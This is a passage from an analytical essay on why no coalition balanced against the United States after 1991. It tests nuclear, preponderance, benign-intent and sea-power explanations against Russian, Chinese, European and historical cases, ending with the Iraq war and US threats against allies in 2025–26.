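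The provisions on nuclear use were less relaxed. In 1982 the Soviet Union had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia now reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attacker had an agreement with a nuclear state or acted jointly with one, according to *Doctrine Under Dispute* in The Moscow Times. Any east European country that joined NATO would have such an agreement. A government confident in its conventional forces would have had little need for this threat.

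Russia developed its next military doctrine after the Kosovo war. An October 1999 draft, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Russian / Soviet Doctrine*, favoured a multipolar world over one dominated by a superpower that was quick to use force and willing to bypass the United Nations. Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, approved the final text on 21 April 2000. The English translation in the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine* describes the doctrine as a document for a transitional period in which Russia was reorganising its armed forces.

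Nikolai Sokov, in *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*, says the important change was that the provisions for limited nuclear use became more detailed, which he considers a qualitatively new stage in Russian nuclear thinking. Limited use means firing a few nuclear weapons without starting an all-out exchange, for example to stop a conventional war that is going badly. Paul reads the Russian and Chinese doctrines of these years as ruling out a major war with the United States, though this is "not stated in so many words". That is hard to reconcile with the provisions Sokov describes, which make most sense against an opponent with stronger conventional forces, most obviously NATO.

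The doctrines suggest that Russia was weak but that its planners believed it could still deter an attack. It could not match NATO's conventional forces, so it relied more heavily on nuclear weapons. But a published doctrine is also a warning to foreign governments, and a state that depends on deterrence has reason to sound confident in it. The texts are therefore weak evidence that Russian leaders felt safe, but better evidence of conventional weakness, because the drafters had no reason to advertise it.

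Russia's 2001 friendship treaty with China helps show which factor mattered more, because it committed the two countries to preserving nuclear deterrence but not to a common defence. They agreed to consult immediately if either thought it faced a threat of aggression, to work together to maintain the global strategic balance, and to support the main agreements on strategic stability. The most important of these agreements was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which helped keep both countries' nuclear missiles effective.

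The nuclear explanation accounts for this choice fairly well. Weakness alone should make a frightened state more eager for allies, but Russia did not insist on one. American preponderance can also account for the choice, if Russian leaders thought that China would refuse or would add too little strength to matter. Some doubted that Russia's deterrent was secure. Monteiro's article "Unrest Assured" cites a 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press for the claim that the United States had a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike. If Russian leaders had believed this, the nuclear explanation would predict that they would urgently try to protect their missiles or find a nuclear ally.

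Paul gives three reasons why the major powers did not fear conquest. The first is their nuclear weapons, which he thinks provide basic security even in small numbers. The second is that the United States avoided intervening directly in secessionist movements in Russia, China and India. The third is that nationalist resistance had made it impractical to occupy another country permanently, as the Americans learned in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan. The second reason is a limited form of benign intent. Russian leaders could distrust the United States over Kosovo and still see that it was not arming the Chechens.

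### China: what the Party texts say about American power

China is a harder case for the nuclear explanation. For most of this period it had only about twenty missiles that could reach the whole continental United States, all of them liquid-fuelled and in fixed positions. This force was enough for deterrence by Waltz's standard but not by stricter ones. Charles Glaser, in the symposium that Simms introduced, notes that China was slow to modernise it. The force also grew slowly, while China invested heavily in conventional weapons for use against the American navy.

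Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) bases its account of this policy on a database of Communist Party documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. These are more useful than speeches to foreign audiences because many record private discussions. Doshi pays particular attention to official guidelines, formulas that express a consensus among the leadership and can be tracked from year to year.

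Doshi writes that Chinese leaders regarded the United States as almost an ally against the Soviet Union until three events changed their view: the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and the Soviet collapse. They then called the United States China's "main adversary". They responded with the guideline of "hiding capabilities and biding time", which they tied explicitly to the "international balance of forces". While American power was so great, they would avoid confrontation and quietly weaken its hold over China. Doshi calls this "blunting" and dates it from 1989 to 2008, when the financial crisis led them to judge the United States weaker and to act more boldly.

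China had been moving toward sea control, which means holding distant waters for its own use. After the three shocks it tried to blunt American naval power by turning to sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from operating near the Chinese coast. The leadership resolved to "catch up in some areas and not others". It put off buying aircraft carriers because they were expensive, American forces could easily sink them, and it feared they would alarm China's neighbours. Instead, China built mines, submarines and the world's first anti-ship ballistic missile.

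This is good evidence for the preponderance explanation. Chinese leaders believed the United States threatened them and gave its power as their reason for holding back. They also worried about the regional reaction that preponderance theorists expect a challenger to provoke. Doshi finds that China joined Asian organisations in the 1990s partly to obstruct American plans for them and partly to reassure neighbours who might otherwise join a coalition against it. Economic dependence also constrained China. Congress could revoke its normal access to the American market, and Chinese negotiators worked to make that access permanent.

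The texts do not show that nuclear weapons were irrelevant. Officials may have taken deterrence for granted when they discussed diplomacy and naval spending, and a country that feared invasion could not safely have spent two decades biding its time. But a nuclear arsenal could do little about many of the dangers that alarmed the Party, such as trade sanctions, political subversion and an American fleet near Taiwan. Nuclear weapons may have made it safe for China to wait until the United States was less dominant.

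Preponderance also has difficulty explaining China's behavior, because Chinese leaders did not conclude that all resistance was futile. They spent heavily on the mines, submarines and missiles to limit the United States when its lead was enormous, so under the broad test China had already begun balancing. Chinese leaders seem to have responded to American power by avoiding a contest for global reach and choosing cheaper weapons for use close to home.

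Doshi's critics mainly dispute his account of China's ultimate aims. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, objects that the statements he quotes do not show that China wants to become the sole superpower. But it accepts that China had long seen the American-led order as its main threat and had worked for decades to limit its exposure. Only this long-standing view of the threat and China's response to it matter for explaining Chinese restraint before 2008.

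Public speeches deserve less weight. *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (Jiang 2012) reprints the report he gave as Party leader to its congress in September 1997. He said that the economic, scientific and technological gap with developed countries put China under great pressure. He also said that the world was becoming multipolar and that a long period of peace might be possible. Foreign governments and investors were also listening, so this optimism does not show that Chinese leaders felt secure. Jiang's admission of weakness is more credible and agrees with the Party texts, although he was also using it to argue for economic reform.

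### Europe and Japan: able to compete, but protected

Western Europe and Japan had the money and technology to compete with the United States, and most of their governments did not fear it. Extended deterrence gave Germany and Japan a kind of nuclear security, but only against countries other than the United States. For these two states, the nuclear explanation therefore depends on trust in American intentions. Among these allies, only Britain and France had arsenals that could, in principle, have deterred the United States itself.

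Glaser uses Europe as the main evidence against preponderance. The European Union had a larger economy than the United States, and enough people and technology to compete with it. Yet its members let their defence spending fall relative to American spending. To explain why, Glaser quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who called the United States "Europe's ally and protector".

Glaser argues that if Europeans had feared the United States, they would at least have made a visible attempt to balance against it, even if disunity had defeated them. Since there was no such attempt, Glaser concludes that they were not trying, rather than trying and failing.

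Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Glaser treats the European Union as if it could act like a single country, which they consider highly improbable. Its members had separate governments, armies and foreign policies. Simon Bromley, another contributor to the symposium, agrees that Europe could not realize its military potential without a serious political union, and he saw no sign of one. If European leaders foresaw this, the absence of visible attempts proves little.

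The record of European defence cooperation favours Glaser. Brooks and Wohlforth approvingly cite Charles Kupchan's view that Europeans strengthened this cooperation because they feared the United States was losing interest in protecting them. Erik Voeten, also writing in the symposium, adds that Europeans had learned from crises such as Kosovo that they could not always rely on American help. European leaders were disunited, but they still tried to coordinate their forces, however imperfectly, in case the United States left. They could at least have tried to do the same if they had feared an American attack.

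The closest thing to a counterexample came in April 2003, after the fall of Baghdad, when France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg held a meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit". The four governments proposed a military planning headquarters separate from NATO's. Britain opposed the idea, so European disunity was an obstacle in this case. But the four also reaffirmed their partnership with the United States, and none began a large military build-up.

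Voeten compares how two German chancellors dealt with the United States. In the early 1980s Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles, although most Germans wanted to postpone their arrival, because West Germany needed protection from the Soviet Union. Two decades later Gerhard Schröder could oppose the Iraq war at much less risk because the Soviet threat had ended, but Germany still did not arm against the United States. Japan had less freedom to defy the United States because it continued to rely on American protection. Glaser observes that Japan and South Korea worried about a possible threat from China, not from the United States.

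Benign intent therefore better explains why Europe and Japan did not try to balance against the United States, while disunity explains why a European attempt might have failed. Whether Europeans would really have tried is a counterfactual question for the period before 2008, and their responses to American policy in 2025 and 2026 are a more direct test.

### Wealthy and middle-sized states outside the alliances

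Sweden, Switzerland and Brazil had neither nuclear weapons nor an American guarantee, and no quarrel with Washington serious enough to make them fear attack. They were not worried about American power, though they should have been if a state without nuclear protection must match the strongest power or find allies against it. Sweden cut its defence spending roughly in half as a share of output between the end of the Cold War and 2008, and it drew closer to NATO.

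South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities the same year. These governments gave up a deterrent, or the option of one, just as the United States was becoming the only superpower. The scale of American power can explain why countries of their size did not try to match American forces, but a small nuclear arsenal costs far less than a global navy. Giving up this cheaper protection suggests that they did not think they needed it against the United States. They also had other reasons, including South Africa's political transition and the end of the fighting near its borders.

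### Extreme self-help

Iraq, Serbia, Libya, Iran and North Korea had reason to fear the United States and lacked a secure nuclear force to deter it. Monteiro describes states in this position as being in "extreme self-help", meaning that no world government protects them, they cannot be sure of other states' intentions, they are too weak to deter a great power, and no great power is willing and able to sponsor them. Weak states often face the first three conditions, but the fourth is peculiar to unipolarity, because the only great power is the one they fear.

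During the Cold War, a state with neither the bomb nor American protection could hope for help from the Soviet Union. Under unipolarity, the remaining nuclear powers can defend themselves but cannot project enough force to protect a distant client, and they have little reason to take the risk because their own survival is not in danger. Monteiro expects most weak states to accommodate the United States and a few to resist, especially those whose local enemies are American allies. Without a sponsor, the states that resist have to improve their own defences, and nuclear weapons offer the most reliable protection.

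Iraq shows how much losing a sponsor could matter. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed but was withdrawing from commitments abroad. After the American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 1999 Serbia hoped that Russia would pressure NATO into stopping its bombing, but by mid-May Russia was pressing Serbia to accept a settlement.

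Monteiro explains the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes in a similar way. Iran's began in the 1950s and gained new momentum around the end of the Cold War, after Ali Khamenei, who favoured nuclear weapons, succeeded a supreme leader who had opposed them. Inspectors then discovered Iraq's secret programme, and the United States increased its military presence in the region. North Korea's programme dates from the 1960s. In Monteiro's account, its leaders avoided openly crossing the nuclear threshold during the 1990s because they feared a preventive attack. After American policy became more aggressive in late 2001, they moved quickly to acquire a weapon.

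Michael Beckley, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, doubts that unipolarity had much to do with states seeking nuclear weapons. He points out that no country had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and argues that states seek these weapons mainly because of local enemies, whatever the global distribution of power. During the Cold War, most states with a great-power ally still developed or considered nuclear weapons in case their protector abandoned them. He also argues that a unipole has less reason to attack small states, because it no longer has to worry that a rival superpower will gain from a local defeat.

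Monteiro first replied that the most hostile states already had programmes. He adds that nuclear weapons are more valuable to a weak state without a sponsor, but that a preventive war against such a state is also less dangerous for the United States, because no other great power will intervene. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Libya gave up its programme soon afterward, and Iran accepted limits in 2015. The fourth programme, North Korea's, succeeded, which Monteiro attributes partly to the damage North Korea could do to South Korea in a war.

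Beckley's claim already needed qualifying when he made it in 2015. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared nuclear reactor. American intelligence officials dated its construction to about 2001 and said that it was meant to make plutonium for weapons, which Syria denied. If they were right, a former Soviet client began a weapons programme under unipolarity. But Syria's main enemy was Israel, which had nuclear weapons, so the case also supports Beckley's argument about local threats. A later Saudi warning supports it too. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia would follow if Iran built a bomb, though this conditional threat is not evidence of a programme.

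One disputed new programme in nearly a quarter of a century is weak support for the idea that unipolarity drives weak states to seek nuclear weapons. Changes in existing programmes are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. The timing of changes in North Korea's programme is consistent with a response to the United States. Only one of the three causes Monteiro gives for Iran's renewed effort was American; the others were a change of leader and a neighbour's programme. Libya responded to danger by giving way. Monteiro's theory is hard to refute with any single case because it allows weak states either to accommodate or to resist.

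These states show that fear could produce resistance despite the enormous American lead. None of them tried to match American power, but Iran and North Korea accepted sanctions and the risk of attack to strengthen their deterrents against the United States. Both the benign-intent explanation and the simple nuclear explanation predict that frightened, unprotected states will seek security. The lack of a willing sponsor helps explain why these states sought it through their own weapons rather than an alliance.

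### Different reasons for different states

No single explanation fits all these groups. Russia's conventional forces were too weak to compete with America's, and it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Chinese leaders postponed a larger challenge because they thought the United States was too strong. Most European governments and Japan did not see the United States as a threat. The small hostile states could not find a major power to lead them.

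These reasons may also have reinforced one another. Since no coalition could match the United States without several of its allies, those allies' trust in Washington was enough to rule one out, whatever Russia and China wanted. Brooks and Wohlforth, in Simms's symposium, note that the American alliance system included more than 60 countries and about 80 percent of the world's military spending. American power looked overwhelming to Russia and China, and held them back, partly because so many other capable states trusted the United States enough to side with it.

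## Comparing dominant powers before nuclear weapons and alliances during the Cold War

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Layne quotes Monteiro's claim that without nuclear weapons "a unipolar world would quickly disappear." Dominant powers before 1945 offer a test of this claim because none of them had nuclear weapons. If one state kept a commanding lead for long periods and no coalition took it away, that would be evidence against the claim. The Cold War allows the reverse test, because several states had nuclear weapons and still had to decide whether they needed allies.

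### Land powers and sea powers since 1495

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of alliances among the great powers. They first studied whether coalitions formed against the strongest land power in Europe between 1495 and 1999. As Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. The great powers also did not balance against sea powers that came equally close to dominating the global system.

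Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared the concentration of power in the global maritime system with the number and size of the alliances that great powers formed with and against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer than coalitions against dominant land powers in Europe. As maritime power became more concentrated, hostile coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

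The proposed reason is that armies threaten other great powers more than navies do. A large army can invade, seize territory and replace a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and wants access to markets, which it can get without ruling other great powers. Levy and Thompson's examples are the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Other governments may resent a sea power's terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. They may even want the sea power as an ally, for protection against a dangerous neighbour, for trade, or for a share of the spoils in a war they expect it to win.

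Industrial growth strengthened the commercial motive. The essay *By Land or by Sea* (2025) argues that after the Napoleonic Wars it became much easier to gain power through industry and trade than through conquest. Ships now carry 90 percent of traded goods by weight. A country that depends on this trade has reason to cooperate with the navy that protects the shipping, though that navy could also block it.

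During the First World War, people disagreed about how harmless sea power was. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell, whom Levy and Thompson quote, argued that the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism" because sea power did not encroach on social and political freedom. A year later the German historian Otto Hintze, whom Layne quotes, wrote that Germany's aim in the war could only be to make England give up its claim to absolute supremacy at sea. Each man was defending his own country in wartime. Still, France and Russia, two of the strongest continental states, sided with Britain, so they had evidently decided that the German army was the greater danger.

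Britain sometimes faced hostile coalitions. Between 1778 and 1780, France, Spain and the Dutch Republic went to war with it while its army was fighting in America. France and Spain hoped to recover territory, and the Dutch were commercial and naval rivals. The episode fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, and their finding that coalitions against sea powers were rare but did occur.

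The result for sea powers is hard to interpret because the preponderance explanation predicts it too. The European result helps to separate the two ideas because the great powers on land combined against the leader when it approached dominance, so a growing lead did not by itself discourage them. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that no land power in modern Europe gained a large enough lead to make resistance look hopeless. That answer is reasonable, but it means that modern European history includes no land power above their threshold and cannot be used as evidence that the threshold exists.

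For much of the nineteenth century, Britain led the world in naval power, industry and finance, yet no coalition of great powers formed to take that lead away. No state had nuclear weapons then, so they cannot be necessary to explain why states leave a dominant sea power alone.

Whether this applies to the United States depends on how closely it resembles Britain. The British army was small enough that the continental powers could defend themselves against it without a coalition. After 1991, the United States had both the strongest navy and an army that could cross an ocean and fight a large land war. It had sent about half a million troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991 for the war over Kuwait, and it kept troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea. Levy and Thompson themselves cautioned in 2007 that the European and global systems of the past five centuries had distinctive arrangements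 that probably do not generalise to other systems.

### Ancient and non-European systems

Theorists developed balance-of-power theory from European history and then tested it mostly on the same history. Nine scholars tested it on other cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). The group's related book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has eight case studies: Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities that faced Persia in the fifth century BCE, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), India from about 600 to 232 BCE, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

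Hegemony here means effective control by one state over another's foreign policy. A system counts as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours remain outside its control. By this standard, hegemony was repeatedly the outcome, as with Rome and the Chinese state of Qin, which conquered its last major rival in 221 BCE. A balance among several independent powers was not the normal condition, contrary to what balance-of-power theory predicts.

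By contrast, Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, describes multipolarity as the most common structure of international systems. One of his examples is China's Warring States, which Kaufman and colleagues treat as a triumph of domination. Both descriptions are accurate, because several states competed for more than two centuries before Qin conquered them all. The classification depends on whether one considers how long the competition lasted or how it ended.

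Judged by outcomes alone, these cases would refute the theory. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also looked at whether states had tried to prevent hegemony by forming alliances, building up their own power or copying the leader's methods. They counted an effort as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system, so joining the strongest state against a local rival did not qualify. Glaser cited this research as evidence that states usually tried to stop a would-be hegemon but could not act together well enough to succeed.

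Such efforts can fail in several ways. Distant states may leave the fighting to those on the front line, which may then accept a mild form of subordination to avoid destruction. An ambitious ruler can reward one member of a coalition for staying out. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's chapter on China emphasises these divide-and-conquer tactics, which included bribing officials inside rival states. Governments may also misjudge who is most dangerous, and a coalition that weakens an old hegemon can help a new one rise. Even a ruler who sees the danger may fail to copy the leading state's army or administration, because reform takes power or wealth from influential people at home.

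This history contradicts Monteiro's claim in its general form, since Roman dominance lasted for centuries without nuclear weapons. Monteiro could fairly reply that Rome kept its position by conquering its rivals or controlling their policies. The United States left Russia and China independent and free to arm, and few earlier hegemons did that. East Asia under China's Ming dynasty is a closer comparison. Korea and Vietnam accepted a subordinate rank but governed themselves for most of the period, although Ming armies occupied Vietnam for two decades in the early fifteenth century. David Kang, who wrote the chapter, attributes the system's stability to China's power, trade and Chinese identity, so the case is not evidence for power alone.

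The ancient cases also partly support the preponderance explanation. They show that collective-action problems can ruin a coalition even when its members face conquest. These problems would presumably be worse when the danger is smaller, as it was for most states after 1991. But the ancient states generally tried to balance and failed, whereas after 1991 few states with the means to lead a coalition even proposed one. The ancient failures explain why an attempt might have collapsed, but they explain much less well why governments with large economies and modern armies made no attempt.

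Preponderance theorists can answer that many of the ancient efforts aimed to stop a state from becoming dominant, whereas the United States was already dominant. The better comparison is with the period after an ancient hegemon had won. Kaufman and colleagues predict from balance-of-power theory that, in such a period, opposition will return as the dominant state loses the ability to enforce its position. Assyria's fall is consistent with this prediction. Babylonians and Medes joined forces and destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE, when the empire was already in trouble.

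Subjects of Assyria who rebelled could expect it to send an army against them. Germany or Japan could have doubled its defence budget in 1995 without risking an American attack, and American officials often complained that their allies spent too little. The lack of open opposition under Assyrian rule is therefore much better evidence of intimidation than the lack of it among America's allies.

Nexon adds, in the blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that a weak version of balance-of-power theory can be saved only by separating the pressures on states from predictions about how the whole system will turn out. On this view, the missing coalition after 1991 is less strange than the realists of 1993 thought, but it still needs explaining, because states under pressure from a dominant power have often made at least some effort to resist.

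### Nuclear-armed states that still wanted allies

Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960, and both remained treaty allies of the United States against the Soviet Union until the Soviet collapse. If a nuclear arsenal made allies unnecessary, both should have lost interest in alliances. Their behaviour suggests that a nuclear-armed state can still want protection from others.

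Supporters of the nuclear explanation can reply that the British and French forces were small. Both countries at first relied on bombers, which a surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground. This reply is reasonable for the 1950s and most of the 1960s, but it becomes weaker after Britain began ballistic-missile submarine patrols in 1968 and France in 1972, because submarines at sea are very hard to find. Neither country left the alliance afterward. Anyone who accepts Waltz's view that a few missiles were enough for China in the 1990s should also accept that Britain and France were secure by the 1970s.

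The alliance also did things that a nuclear arsenal could not. It kept American troops in Europe, limited the dangers of a rearmed West Germany and protected West German territory, which lay between France and the Soviet army. A French president could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on Paris, but less credibly for an attack on Hamburg. Britain and France may therefore have felt sure of their own survival and still wanted allies for other reasons. Nuclear weapons could then still explain why states felt sure of their survival, but that security alone would not explain why no coalition formed against the United States. If secure states join alliances for other reasons, a secure Russia or China could also have had reasons to form one.

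France offers the best evidence that nuclear weapons weaken a state's wish for allies. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated military command and required foreign troops to leave the country. He doubted that an American president would risk American cities to save French ones, and France by then had nuclear weapons. Having the bomb made French leaders more willing to reject American direction, but France stayed in the alliance and continued to plan with it for a war in Europe rather than face the Soviet Union alone.

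China, too, still wanted a powerful partner after it acquired nuclear weapons. It first tested one in 1964, when its alliance with the Soviet Union had already broken down in practice. After the border fighting of 1969, its leaders turned to the United States as a partner against the Soviet army on China's frontier, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The two countries never formed a formal alliance, and China's small nuclear force was too vulnerable to count as secure by the stricter standards.

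The Soviet Union is a more difficult case for the simple nuclear explanation. Layne observes that the two superpowers continued an intense conventional arms race after each could destroy the other. He adds that the United States kept its nuclear superiority and its unmatched reach overseas into the mid-1960s. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces and its ability to send conventional forces abroad. The nuclear explanation predicts more missiles, but transport aircraft and an ocean-going navy are harder to explain if a secure arsenal satisfies a state. Monteiro's conditional version fits this case better, because the United States was openly trying to contain Soviet power and so did not meet his two conditions.

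These cases are a limited guide to the years after 1991. Britain and France belonged to an existing alliance whose strongest member, the United States, paid much of the cost. Russia and China would have had to create an alliance against the United States, with no comparable sponsor. The Cold War record shows that nuclear states often still want allies when a superpower offers to be one, but not that they would have accepted the much greater burden of opposing the United States on their own.

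### The Soviet Union under an American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Layne calls 1945 its first unipolar moment. He quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who calculated that American factories then produced more than half of the world's output and that the country held about half of the world's monetary reserves. Only the United States could send air and naval forces over long distances. Yet the Soviet Union, in Layne's words, "competed hard to balance U.S. power."

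Layne uses the Soviet case to dispute Monteiro's claim that fear of nuclear war prevents rising powers from competing with a unipole. The case is a weak test of that claim because Monteiro's argument covers states with a second-strike capability, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until its test of August 1949. A nuclear monopoly threatens only one side, so it does not produce mutual deterrence. On Monteiro's reasoning, a major power with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector should balance. The Soviet Union did, and its crash programme to build an atomic bomb is consistent with that reasoning.

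The case is harder to explain by preponderance. The American share of world output was higher than it would be after the Cold War, and the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people in a war fought largely on its own territory. Yet Soviet leaders did not conclude that competition was futile. Brooks and Wohlforth could object that economic output exaggerates the American lead, because the Soviet army occupied half of Europe and the United States had quickly sent most of its soldiers home. If the Soviet Union was already a military great power, the system was not unipolar and the case falls outside their theory. Even so, the case shows that a very large lead in wealth and technology does not on its own prevent a determined government from arming.

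China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 supports this conclusion. China had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had only just tested one, yet the Chinese army attacked American forces as they approached China's border. Layne cites the case as evidence that overwhelming nuclear superiority may fail to prevent a conventional war. China's treaty with the Soviet Union may have made its leaders less afraid of American retaliation. They were also reacting to a large land army close to their territory, the kind of threat that Levy and Thompson expect to provoke resistance.

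Western Europe responded to the same American power in the opposite way. In April 1949, while the American nuclear monopoly was still intact, ten European countries joined the United States and Canada in signing the North Atlantic Treaty. They allied with the richer and more technologically advanced superpower against the one whose army was nearby. Superior power alone does not easily explain why American strength alarmed the Soviet Union but attracted France. Perceived intentions and geography each explain part of the difference.

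### Distance and sea power as a fourth explanation

Distance and sea power offer another reason why no coalition formed after 1991. The United States was across an ocean from every other major power and needed ships and aircraft to reach them, so it threatened their territory less than an equally strong neighbour would have. Walt had already included proximity in his balance-of-threat theory, but Levy and Thompson make a separate claim about sea powers and test it over several centuries.

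Frendem explains why states on the same continent concentrate on each other. A government that joins a coalition against a distant leader has fewer forces to guard its own frontiers, and its neighbours may side with the leader against it. Building a navy also takes money from the army it needs at home. Frendem expects an offshore power to take advantage of this through a strategy he calls "divide and deter", promising support to some continental states and threatening others so that no strong alliance forms among them. He tests the theory on European politics between 1683 and 1913, before nuclear weapons, and reports strong support for it.

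The protection that water gives states has varied over time. Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had no consistent effect in their cases. The Aegean and the Hellespont hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans used the Mediterranean to move armies and messages around their empire. Modern technology has reduced the protection. Levy and Thompson note that the leading sea powers have also become leading air and space powers. Missiles cannot occupy a city, but they can cross the Pacific in about half an hour.

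Sea powers have been dangerous to weaker peoples. Britain conquered much of India while the great powers of Europe had little reason to fear a British invasion. Levy and Thompson therefore limit their argument to relations among leading powers. The pattern was similar after 1991, when Iraq and Serbia had much more reason than France or China to expect an American attack on their territory.

Under the fourth explanation, governments may have been unworried about American intentions because an invasion across an ocean was difficult and offered the United States little. Their lack of worry therefore doesn't by itself show that they trusted American leaders. Confidence of this kind would survive an unfriendly president more easily than confidence in American promises or institutions would. The two explanations still overlap, since a sea power seems less threatening partly because others believe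 it wants trade rather than territory.

Distance also weakens the preponderance explanation. A larger American lead may have coincided with less opposition because many states did not see it as a danger, and so never considered whether they could match it. China is the main exception, but the American forces that worried its leaders most were already in the western Pacific.

The sea-power record suggests that nuclear missiles may have reinforced a protection that water already provided. Nuclear weapons would then matter most for states that water protects little, such as Russia, which shares a continent with NATO's armies. Japan and Brazil faced no American invasion even though they had no nuclear weapons of their own. If distance and limited American territorial aims kept such states calm, they should tolerate considerable American economic pressure without arming, but react sharply to an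 American claim on their land.

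## Testing benign intent when American conduct changed

Comparing different states leaves doubt about whether trust in the United States explains their behavior, because the governments that trusted it also differed from the others in wealth, geography and alliances. Following the same governments through a change in American conduct removes much of that doubt. The benign-intent explanation can be tested when governments come to expect American attack or coercion while American power and everyone's nuclear forces stay roughly the same. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the second presidency of Donald Trump, which began in January 2025, come close to these conditions.

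### The Iraq war: opinion fell, military effort did not rise

Pew Research Center's *Views of a Changing World 2003* (2003) reported that 48 percent of Britons and 34 percent of Italians had a favourable view of the United States in mid-March 2003, days before the invasion, down from 75 and 70 percent in Pew's figures for mid-2002. In Russia the share fell from 61 to 28 percent. After the fall of Baghdad it recovered to 70 percent in Britain, but only 43 percent of the French and 45 percent of Germans were favourable, down from 61 percent in both countries a year earlier. In Indonesia the share fell from 61 to 15 percent. PBS (2004) reported that European opinion had dropped again by early 2004.

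By June 2003, 76 percent of the French thought Western Europe should take a more independent approach to security and diplomacy, up from 60 percent in April 2002. In Germany 57 percent agreed.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, found that opposition to the war brought no measurable shift in hard power. The European Union's total defence spending kept declining while its politicians increasingly talked about defence. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this to European voters, who liked the idea of an independent foreign policy but did not want to pay for one.

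The forces the EU planned were poorly suited to opposing the United States. It wanted a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers and several 1,500-strong "battle groups", seven of which were due by 2007. These were national units that governments could lend for peacekeeping or for a crisis like those in the Balkans. Unless budgets rose, paying for them would mean spending less on the advanced weapons Europe would have needed to compete with American forces.

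Several countries strengthened their alliance ties with the United States. NATO took command of the peacekeeping force in Afghanistan, which included French and German soldiers, in August 2003. Seven more countries joined NATO in 2004, and France returned to the integrated military command in 2009, 43 years after de Gaulle had withdrawn from it. Even Russia moved closer to the American position on Iran's nuclear program. In 2003, after learning more about the program, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and arranged for the fuel from the reactor it was building there to be returned to Russia.

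This record fits poorly with the benign-intent explanation. In 2003 the United States started a war that most of the world opposed, and its reputation collapsed in allied and unallied countries alike, while its power stayed about the same. If goodwill had been preventing a coalition, one should have formed then, or at least a few states should have increased their defence budgets.

The reply, which Lieber and Alexander made in 2005, is that the major powers disliked the war but did not expect to be attacked themselves. They thought that most countries either shared American interests in fighting terrorism or had no direct stake. The polling supports them. Among French and German respondents with an unfavourable view of the United States, 74 percent in each country blamed President George W. Bush, not America in general. About three-quarters of the public in both countries thought Iraqis would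 be better off without Saddam Hussein. Although 85 percent of the French said that Washington ignored their country's interests, that is much less dangerous to France than a threat of attack.

This reply is convincing, but it makes the Iraq war a weak test. France and Germany feared American attack or coercion no more in 2004 than in 2001, so their inaction neither supports the benign-intent explanation nor counts heavily against it. The war is stronger evidence against the looser claim that other states accepted American power because they admired the United States or thought its conduct legitimate. Admiration and perceived legitimacy both fell sharply, and no coalition formed. Among South Korean critics of the United States, 72 percent blamed the country in general and 20 percent blamed the president, so they had less reason to wait for a new president, yet South Korea kept its alliance.

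### Threats against allies, 2025–26

Trump's second term is a better test because the United States threatened its allies. He raised tariffs on Canada and Mexico, saying they had done too little to stop fentanyl smuggling. He raised the tariffs on Canada by another ten percentage points after Ontario paid for a television advertisement criticising his trade policy. He spoke of making Canada the 51st state and of taking back the Panama Canal zone. He repeatedly demanded Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and threatened tariffs on European states that opposed him. He also suggested that the United States might leave NATO.

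At least one allied government changed its official assessment of the United States. In December 2025 Danish military intelligence warned that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". It had issued no such warning in 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion. In January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which made American threats against other countries in the region harder to dismiss.

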